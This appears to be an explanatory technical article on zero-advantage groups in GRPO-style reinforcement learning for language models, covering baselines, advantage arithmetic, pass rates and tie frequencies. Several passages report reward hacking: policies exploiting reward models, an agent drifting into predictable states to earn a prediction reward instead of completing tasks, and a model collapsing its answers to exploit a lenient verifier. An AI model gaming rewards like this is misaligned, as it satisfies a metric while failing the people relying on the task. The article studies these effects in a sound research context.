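# When every sampled response fails: zero-advantage prompts in group-relative reinforcement learning

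## How group-relative reinforcement learning works

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt, and the training step raises the probability of the attempts that did better than the rest and lowers the probability of those that did worse. If every attempt fails and gets the same mark, the comparison favors none of them. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and many later methods change only one or two terms in its formula.

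### Prompts, responses and verifiers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, here the possible next tokens. A prompt is one training task, and a response is one complete sampled attempt at it, which many papers call a rollout. Because the model samples tokens at random, eight responses to one prompt can all differ and reach several different answers.

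The verifier is the program that checks a response and assigns its reward. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, list the common forms of verifier: a comparison of final answers or symbolic expressions for mathematics, a run of tests for code, and a parser or schema for structured output. The reward is usually binary. In *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system, uses 1 and −1.

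Earlier practice was to score responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict how good a response is. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used one. Two responses rarely tie exactly under a reward model because its scores are graded, whereas ties are common with a verifier, which gives only two possible scores. But a verifier is harder to exploit. *DAPO* uses one because reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that scores well without being good.

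The verifier also scores a response only once it is complete. It gives one number for the whole response, which could reach 20,480 tokens in the *DAPO* runs, and that number doesn't indicate which step of the reasoning went wrong.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate a verifier's mark with respect to the model's parameters, since a response is either right or wrong. The probability of producing that response, however, does change smoothly with the parameters, and the policy gradient works through it:

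$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(q,o)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is a sampled response, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives the response. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. The size of the weight $w$ sets how far to move them, and its sign sets whether the response becomes more or less likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same weight applies to every token.

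Much of language-model training fits this formula, as *DeepSeekMath* shows for several methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given solutions, gives every example a weight of 1. Online rejection sampling fine-tuning draws responses from the current model, reinforces all the correct ones equally and discards the incorrect ones. The reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in how they compute $w$.

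The oldest and simplest choice, known as REINFORCE, sets $w$ equal to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update raises the probability of a correct response, while an incorrect one contributes nothing. If the rewards are −1 and 1 instead, the update also lowers the probability of an incorrect response. The individual updates differ, but the expected gradient is the same up to a factor of two. If the verifier gave 10 for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one, the expected gradient would still be the same as with 0 and 1, but every update would strongly raise the probability of whatever response the model happened to sample. The resulting noise would obscure the one-point difference between right and wrong answers.

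Subtracting a baseline removes that common part. The weight becomes the reward minus a reference value $b$, and this difference is the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof that the subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero:

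$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The argument holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. The choice of baseline therefore affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, and a good baseline estimates the reward the model would ordinarily get on that prompt.

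### Three baselines

Plain REINFORCE uses either no baseline or the same constant baseline for every prompt. With a baseline of 0.5, a success on a trivial prompt gets the same advantage as a success on a prompt the model almost never solves, even though only the second success is unexpected.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method for language models, learns its baseline with a separate value model. At each token, this model estimates the reward still to come, and the advantage measures how the outcome compares with that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory use and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward.

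GRPO replaces the learned estimate of the model's usual reward with a measured one. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. This removes the need for a second network but requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per prompt and *DAPO* drew 16, while the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the open-source training library TRL, is 8.

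### The GRPO advantage

For the $i$-th response in a group, with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numerator is the reward minus the baseline, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages to a common spread. Many versions, including the one in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability. Every token of the response has the same $A_i$.

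The objective also includes clipping, which removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than a set amount, commonly 20 per cent in either direction, from its value under the policy that sampled it. Clipping matters only when the training program makes several updates on one batch of responses, because on the first update the current policy is identical to the one that sampled them.

The KL term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. PPO conventionally folds this penalty into the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, so it never enters the advantage. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and is 0.001 in the DeepSeek-R1-style configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Many recent recipes set it to zero. Liu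 and colleagues argue that the penalty serves to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't need it because its accuracy isn't limited to such a region.

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the group's rewards are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, where the standard deviation is small. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes that division too.

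The name Dr. GRPO can mislead because the two changes can be applied separately. In Hugging Face's trainer, the loss option named after Dr. GRPO changes only the treatment of length. Division by the standard deviation is a separate setting that is on by default, so a run that uses the Dr. GRPO loss without changing that setting still divides. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) avoids the confusion by testing the length change under a separate name.

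The effect of this choice on final accuracy is less clear. In that last study, which trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for a single run of the standard method. Dr. GRPO's average lead is smaller than the difference between its own two runs, so an experiment of this size can't show which method is more accurate. It is also weak evidence about longer training of larger models.

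### A mixed group in numbers

If two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and correct responses receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For binary rewards with $k$ correct responses out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the two correct responses more probable and the six incorrect ones less probable. The advantages sum to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward.

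With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean would be −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58. The choice of reward values therefore doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO, but it does in Dr. GRPO. There, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 with rewards of 1 and 0, and twice as large with rewards of 1 and −1, so the learning rate has to compensate for the difference.

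The same arithmetic for other mixed groups of eight, with rewards of 0 and 1, gives:

| Correct responses | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO: correct / incorrect | Dr. GRPO: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

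Advantages are largest in magnitude when one response differs from the other seven, positive for a lone success and negative for a lone failure. The table also shows the bias that Liu and colleagues object to, since dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages in an evenly split group but triples them in a group with one success. With a single success, this factor grows with group size, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at up to ten for groups of 64 to 128.

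Large advantages on individual responses do not produce a large overall update, because few responses have them. Bay and Yearick prove that, ignoring clipping, the KL term and length effects, the GRPO update for one mixed group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. The standard deviation is 0.433 for the group with two successes and 0.5, the maximum, for an even split. Dr. GRPO multiplies the same gradient difference by the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.1875 and 0.25 in these two cases.

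The proof that a baseline does not bias the gradient requires the baseline to be independent of the response being scored, but the group mean includes that response's own reward. The leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other $G-1$ rewards, meets the requirement. For a correct response in the example, the other seven rewards average 1/7, so the advantage is 6/7, or about 0.857. The group mean gave 0.75, which is 7/8 of that. The same ratio, $(G-1)/G$, holds for every response in every group, so the two baselines give advantages that differ only by a constant factor, as the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives.

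### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate $p$ of a prompt is the probability that the current model answers it correctly in one attempt. It depends on both the prompt and the model, so it changes during training. It can't be observed directly, but the share of correct responses in a group, 0.25 in the example, is an estimate of it. With only eight responses, the estimate is rough. A prompt whose true pass rate is 0.25 yields exactly two correct responses in eight attempts only about 31 per cent of the time.

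Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct (this $k$ counts attempts, not successes). For independent attempts at one prompt with pass rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A pass rate of 0.25 gives a pass@8 of about 0.90. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its prompts.

One of these quantities can improve without the other. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO training improved its model's accuracy under majority voting over many responses, but did not improve pass@k on either of two mathematics benchmarks. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made correct responses more frequent where the model could already produce them, without extending what it could solve. The result came from one 7B model trained with a learned reward model, and the paper suggested that the use of familiar training questions and plain sampling might be the cause.

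Liu and colleagues used pass@8 for a different purpose, to test whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning. All the base models they examined could answer some of their test questions correctly within eight attempts. But a benchmark average doesn't show how a model does on an individual prompt, and GRPO computes its advantages one prompt at a time. With two successes in a group of eight, the update can make the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. When all eight responses fail, their advantages are all zero.

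## Why a group of failures gives no gradient

A group of eight failures gives no gradient because GRPO compares each reward with the average of the same eight rewards. This depends on three premises: all eight rewards are equal, the baseline is their mean, and the verifier gives one reward to each whole response. Many remedies for failed groups work by making one of these premises false.

### From equal rewards to a zero update

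Suppose every response in a group receives the same reward $c$. The group mean is then also $c$, and subtracting it leaves zero for every response. The standard deviation is zero too, so the plain formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The small constant in the denominator avoids this. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides code in which the constant is one millionth, so the advantage is 0/0.000001 = 0. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it gives zero without needing the constant. A leave-one-out baseline also gives zero, since the other seven rewards average $c$.

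The verifier marks only the whole response, so every token in it has the same zero advantage. The reward-driven part of the update is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} 0\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) = 0$$

The log-probability gradients in this sum are generally not zero, and a small step against any one of them would make that failed response less likely. But each gradient is multiplied by an advantage of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Further updates on the same batch don't help, because the clipped objective multiplies the same zero advantage by a probability ratio.

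The derivation does not depend on the responses being wrong, so eight correct responses also give zero. The responses do not have to resemble each other either, so eight different mistakes produce the same update as one mistake repeated eight times.

| Premise | Ways to make it false |
|---|---|
| All rewards in the group are equal | Obtain a correct response with more samples, hints or demonstrations; add a graded reward such as partial credit |
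| The baseline is the mean of those same rewards | Use a fixed baseline, or a learned one as in PPO |
| Each whole response has one reward | Reward individual steps |

A learned baseline helps only while its prediction differs from the reward. If PPO's value model predicts 0.2 for a prompt and the response scores 0, the advantage is about −0.2. Once the value model has learned that the policy always fails on that prompt, it predicts 0 and the advantage becomes 0 too.

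Step rewards also have to differ from their baseline to produce a gradient, and giving tokens different weights is not enough. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that multiplies each token's update by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on patterns in the model's internal activations. An update of zero stays zero after this multiplication, so for zero-advantage groups the method adds a proxy reward, computed from the same activation patterns, that makes the rewards unequal.

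Dynamic sampling, difficulty filtering and pass-rate curricula leave all three premises in place. They direct training to other prompts.

### The size of the penalty does not matter

If all eight responses get the same reward, whether 0, −1 or −100, the mean equals that reward, and subtracting it leaves eight zeros. Giving every response the same penalty, however large, therefore doesn't push the model away from any of them.

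Pang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct response and −100 for an incorrect one. They point out that a group in which every response fails still contributes nothing to the policy gradient apart from the KL term. Plain REINFORCE would instead lower the probability of every failed response, with a gradient a hundred times as large for a reward of −100 as for −1. Some methods use a fixed baseline to restore a similar effect.

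The size of the penalty also cancels in mixed groups, because the numerator and the standard deviation are both proportional to the gap between the correct and incorrect rewards. With one success in eight, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 100. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, states more generally that multiplying all of a group's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

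Pang and colleagues nevertheless report results that vary with the penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on just two prompts and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Single-attempt accuracy was 58.3 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 65.6 per cent with a penalty of 100. They attribute such differences to the small constant in the denominator and to finite numerical precision. But in a group of eight, the constant changes the advantages by less than two parts in a million, even at the smaller penalty. On another benchmark, AMC23, accuracy was 48.0 per cent at a penalty of 100, 41.0 at 200 and 47.5 at 500. Variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation than the size of the penalty.

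### The update for each number of successes

In symbols, Bay and Yearick's standard-deviation identity for a mixed group with $k$ correct responses out of $G$ is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses.

The proof is short. Each correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Multiplying the gradients by these advantages, adding them up and dividing by $G$ gives

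$$g = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, the fraction reduces to $\sigma$. For a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the multipliers in GRPO and Dr. GRPO are:

| Correct responses $k$ | GRPO multiplier $\sigma$ | Share of GRPO's maximum | Dr. GRPO multiplier $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 |
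| 3 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 |
| 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The contrast between correct and incorrect responses is undefined in the rows for 0 and 8. With no correct responses, for example, there is nothing to average for $\bar{s}_+$. The zero in these rows comes directly from the advantages, which are all zero.

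When a prompt is hard enough that a group loses its last success, the multiplier drops straight from 66 per cent of its maximum to zero. The drop is smaller in larger groups, where one success gives a multiplier of 0.242 for 16 responses and 0.124 for 64.

Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the size of the update, but strictly the update is the standard deviation times the difference between the two average gradients, which depends on the text of the responses. That difference was always 1 in their simulated training run, where each prompt had a single parameter, but it varies from group to group in a language model.

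The multiplier is also the same whether a success is sound or lucky. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* includes a run on a single geometry problem for which the verifier accepted a correct answer with no reasoning. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. A group in which every response failed would not have pushed the model in this direction.

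### Zero advantage, zero reward gradient and zero total gradient

GRPO assigns each response an advantage, which controls the reward-driven part of the update. If the advantage is zero, the reward-driven gradient is zero. Clipping can also remove this gradient from a token whose probability has already moved past the limit, even if the response has a large advantage.

The total gradient also includes any loss terms that don't depend on rewards. The KL term pulls the policy toward the reference model. An entropy bonus, which some recipes add to keep outputs varied, favors spreading probability more evenly over the next tokens. Both can act on an all-fail group, but they don't steer the model toward a correct answer because they don't use the verifier's marks.

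*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this case with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The experiment sampled 512 responses per problem from the MATH collection of competition problems, then trained the model on 190 problems whose responses were either all correct or all incorrect. The paper's default settings were groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The advantage signal vanished, and the KL term dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly hold the policy near the reference instead of improving it.

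The experiment confirms the derivation, but it combined all-pass and all-fail problems, so it doesn't measure the effect of failures alone. The KL term can be dominant and still be small. Its gradient is zero as long as the policy and the reference are identical, so it can't by itself change a model that starts as the reference. It can only counteract changes from other sources, which in ordinary training are mostly mixed groups. The KL term on a failed prompt then partly reverses what the model learned from other prompts.

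*DAPO* drops the KL term. Without that term or an entropy bonus, an all-fail group contributes a gradient of exactly zero. The model's behavior on the failed prompt can still change, because other groups in the batch update the parameters that all prompts share. AdamW, which both *DAPO* and Pang and colleagues use, also applies a running average of earlier gradients, so the parameters keep moving for a while even if a whole batch has a gradient of zero.

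### When a secondary reward breaks the tie

Many training runs reward more than correctness. A length penalty, a format reward or partial credit can give eight wrong answers different scores. The advantages are then no longer zero, and the update favors the wrong answers that did best on the secondary measure.

When all the answers in a group are wrong but their rewards differ, some of them must have positive advantages, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, as *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) also proves. GRPO therefore can't penalize all the responses in a group at once, even when all of them are wrong.

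*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a format reward of one point to any response with the required reasoning and answer tags, the same as the basic reward for a correct answer. If only one of eight wrong answers has the tags, its advantage is +2.65, the same as that of a single correct answer among eight equally well-formatted responses.

The length penalty in *DAPO* can have a similar effect. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, and the trainer subtracts it from the correctness reward of 1 or −1. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, with seven below the threshold and one at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range. The seven shorter answers each get a reward of −1 and the long one gets −1.5. The mean is −1.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the shorter answers each have an advantage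 of +0.38 and the long one has −2.65. GRPO would assign the same advantages if the seven shorter answers were correct and the long one were wrong.

The complete *DAPO* recipe avoids this case because its filter counts correct answers and discards any group that has none. A filter that checked only whether total rewards differed would keep the group. The ablation in *DAPO* suggests that the effect wasn't severe in that setting, since adding the length penalty before the filter was added raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 38 to 41 per cent. The penalty applies only to very long responses, so many failed groups would still have had tied rewards.

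### Dividing by a small standard deviation

The halfway penalty in this example was half a point, but a much smaller penalty would have had almost the same effect. Going one token past the threshold lowers the reward by 1/4,096 of a point, which makes the group's standard deviation about 0.00008. With a constant of one millionth added to the denominator, the advantages are +0.37 and −2.61. In Dr. GRPO they would be about +0.00003 and −0.0002.

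*ViRA* gives the exact advantages for a group of $N$ correct responses in which one receives an extra penalty. However small the penalty, that response has an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$ and each of the others has $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, ignoring the small constant in the denominator of the advantage. The same values hold when all the responses are wrong, because *ViRA*'s general rule allows adding any constant to the rewards.

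Dividing by the standard deviation has a fairly mild effect when rewards are binary. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the standard deviation in a mixed group of eight always lies between 0.331 and 0.5, a factor of 1.51. Fractional rewards remove that lower limit. In that paper's task, a model recommends items, and one version of the reward is the share of 40 people who named the item. If only one person named a group's only hit, that hit gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained normally, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

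Reducing the weight of a secondary reward has almost no effect in a group tied on the main reward, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. *APR* (2026), a paper on shortening model reasoning, makes this point about groups of correct answers that differ only in length.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect of a secondary reward in all-fail groups, using a 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. The secondary reward, with a weight of 0.1, was given for improving predictions of what the agent would observe next. The success rate over the last six evaluations was 1.0 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent in the baseline run without this reward. The agent had settled into predictable situations where it no longer completed tasks. This made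 more groups all-fail, and in those groups the prediction reward could dominate the advantages. With the weight cut tenfold, the largest advantages were still about 7, and the run collapsed again. Advantages this large were possible because the trainer normalized over as many as 200 individual steps instead of four whole attempts.

Two further runs support Wang's explanation. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to 51.6 per cent. Keeping the division but dropping all-fail groups avoided the collapse, but the success rate remained below the baseline at 39.6 per cent. Most conditions had a single run, so the difference between these two remedies is less certain than the collapse, which recurred across model sizes and group sizes.

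Breaking ties was not always harmful. The baseline runs in Wang's study included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which can also separate the scores of failed attempts, and those runs didn't collapse. Avoiding invalid actions helps an agent complete tasks, whereas it can earn prediction rewards by doing nothing useful. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction signal with random noise of equal variance. Success fell to 23.4 per cent but not to zero, so amplified noise did damage even though the agent couldn't exploit it.

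The evidence on length penalties is weaker. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a brevity bonus for correct answers and a separate length term for wrong ones. With a weight of only 0.01 on the term for wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8 to 65.8 per cent over 1,200 steps, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901. Larger weights led to similar collapses. The proposed cause is division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two wrong answers, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, however small the difference in length. Lee and colleagues describe the advantage as diverging as the lengths converge, but its magnitude stays at 1, and only the advantage per token of difference grows without limit.

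Lee and colleagues show that this kind of training is unstable, but their experiment doesn't establish that tied groups are the cause. One of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6 per cent. The printed reward formula also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of the assumption in the analysis.

A simple precaution is to reward brevity only among correct answers, so that wrong answers all get the same reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) prefers this design to that of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose length reward also favors shorter wrong answers. It warns that the Kimi design could encourage the model to shorten its responses just to collect the reward.

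### Partial credit for failures

Graded judgments of quality raise the same problem without a length term. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate two candidate solutions, one correct and one incorrect. Ranking the correct solution higher earned 0.5 or 1, depending on the margin. A tie or a modest error earned −1, and a confident error earned −2. In one example, the model ranked the wrong solution higher and received −1, but the group's mean was −1.125. The advantage before dividing by the standard deviation was therefore +0.125, and the update made the mistaken judgment more likely. A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 has this mean, and the division would raise the advantage to +0.38.

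In a representative batch from early in training, 18 per cent of responses were failures with positive advantages. This figure covers groups with some successes as well as all-fail groups. With graded rewards, a mild failure can score above the mean of a group that contains a few successes and several severe failures.

CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold whenever the mean falls below it. The threshold in these experiments was 0, so the mistaken judgment in the example has an advantage of −1. In a tied group where all eight rewards are −1, every advantage is also −1, because the baseline no longer comes from the group. The published formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would be zero for a tied group.

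CoRPO's measured benefit is small and appears only in the domain it wasn't trained on. After training on coding problems, its pass@16 was 90.1 per cent on mathematics, against 88.8 for GRPO, but 87.2 on coding, against 87.8 for GRPO. After training on mathematics, it led by half a point on coding and trailed by about one point on mathematics. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of no longer reinforcing failures, because CoRPO also reduces the positive advantages of successes in weak groups.

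A positive advantage for a failure is sometimes appropriate. If a program that passes nine of ten tests scores higher than one that passes two, making the higher-scoring program more likely may bring the model closer to a full solution. Garg and colleagues therefore restrict their rule to tasks where correctness is objective but the graded reward is poorly calibrated, so that a higher score among failures doesn't reliably indicate a better attempt.

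## A failed group is not an unsolvable prompt

A group in one training step can fail entirely even when the current model's pass rate on the prompt is above zero. A prompt the model can never solve always produces all-fail groups, but a prompt it solves one time in twenty also produces them about two-thirds of the time in groups of eight.

The probability that all $G$ responses fail is one minus pass@$G$, which equals $(1-p)^G$ if the responses are independent and each is correct with probability $p$. As long as $p$ stays the same, it takes $1/(1-(1-p)^G)$ groups on average to get one with a correct response.

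| Pass rate $p$ | Probability that all 8 fail | Probability that all 16 fail | Average groups of 8 until a success | Average groups of 16 until a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 126 | 63 |

A typical run draws one group per prompt in each epoch (one pass through the training data). After 12 epochs with groups of eight, the model has made 96 attempts at each prompt. If the pass rate on a prompt is 1 per cent, the chance that all 96 attempts fail is still 38 per cent.

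### Inferring the pass rate from failures

After $n$ failures in a row, the pass rate could be zero, but it could also be low and the model unlucky. The usual 95 per cent bound rules out any pass rate that would produce $n$ straight failures less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest pass rate that remains:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right works well once $n$ is above about 20.

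| Failures in a row | Highest compatible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

A failed group of 16 is therefore compatible with a pass rate of one in six. More failures lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero. Even after 512 failures, the standard for "all incorrect" in the experiment on the KL term described earlier, the pass rate could be high enough for about one in 22 groups of eight to contain a success.

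The bound is the highest plausible value, not the most likely one. If a dataset contains many nearly impossible prompts, most of its all-fail groups will come from them. The calculation also assumes a fixed model, but failures from different epochs come from different versions, so adding them up can understate what the latest version can do.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this matters. The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems in five separate runs, with groups of eight. Of the 292 problems with an estimated pass rate of 10 per cent or less, 218 earned no reward in at least one run, but 154 of those earned a reward in another. When the researchers later sampled 128 responses per problem from a single version of the model, it solved 116 of the 218 at least once. The remaining 102 could still have pass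 rates of up to 2.3 per cent.

### Why the average pass rate is misleading

Groups of eight failed responses can be common even when a model's average pass rate is one third, because the dataset can contain many prompts that the model almost always fails and others that it almost always solves. If every prompt had a pass rate of one third, only about 4 per cent of groups would fail completely.

The probability of a zero-advantage group for one prompt is the sum of the all-pass and all-fail probabilities:

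$$D(p,G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick give the same formula. Plotted against $p$, it is a U-shaped curve, lowest at 0.5 and equal to 1 at both ends. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), Nie, Wu and colleagues use this shape to prove that the average pass rate $\bar{p}$ gives too low an estimate. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

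$$\mathbb{E}[D(p,G)] \ge D(\bar{p},G)$$

The two sides are equal if every prompt has the same pass rate. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.05 and half have 0.95, then 66 per cent of groups of eight will tie, whereas only 0.8 per cent would tie if every prompt had the average pass rate of 0.5. The inequality also holds for all-fail groups alone, since $(1-p)^G$ is convex too.

Nie and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At the start of training with groups of two, the average pass rate was 0.325. If every prompt had that pass rate, about 56 per cent of groups would have zero advantage, but they report 90 per cent. They also report that 57.5 per cent of prompts had a pass rate of 0 and 22.5 per cent had a pass rate of 1.

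The 90 per cent is probably too high. If the remaining 20 per cent of prompts all had a pass rate of exactly 0.5, the average would be 0.325 and the calculated rate 0.90, matching both reported numbers. Estimates from two responses per prompt would produce this pattern, because they can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In that case, 57.5 + 22.5 = 80 per cent of pairs actually tied, and the formula gives a higher rate because such rough estimates exaggerate the differences between prompts. The prompts with a "pass rate of 0" would also have failed only twice, which is compatible with a pass rate as high as 78 per cent. The gap that Jensen's inequality predicts is still large, at 80 per cent against 56.

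Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a wider gap in a larger sample of 24,998 groups of eight, drawn from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three mathematics datasets. With the most flexible of four verifiers, the average pass rate was 26.3 per cent. If every response had passed at that rate independently, about 9 per cent of groups would have had zero advantage, but 64.8 per cent did. Xin doesn't separate all-fail groups from all-pass groups, but the average pass rate limits how many could be all-pass. Every mixed group contains at least one correct response, so at most 22 per cent of groups were all-pass and at least 43 per cent were all-fail.

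### How often groups tie in training

Published rates vary widely, partly because papers count different things. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) count only all-fail groups, which their method, LENS, tries to learn from. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counts all ties over 16,882 training steps. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count the groups that do produce a gradient, using software tasks from SWE-Gym. The table also includes Nie and colleagues' training run with groups of four.

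| Source | Model and data | $G$ | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 54.75% all-fail, 14.5% all-pass |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH and Numina 1.5 | 16 | All-fail: nearly 45% early, about 35% at the end |
| Xin | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three mathematics datasets, no training | 8 | 64.8% zero-advantage |
| *EP-GRPO* | GRPO run on MATH | 8 | Zero-advantage: 53.6% early, 61.8% late |
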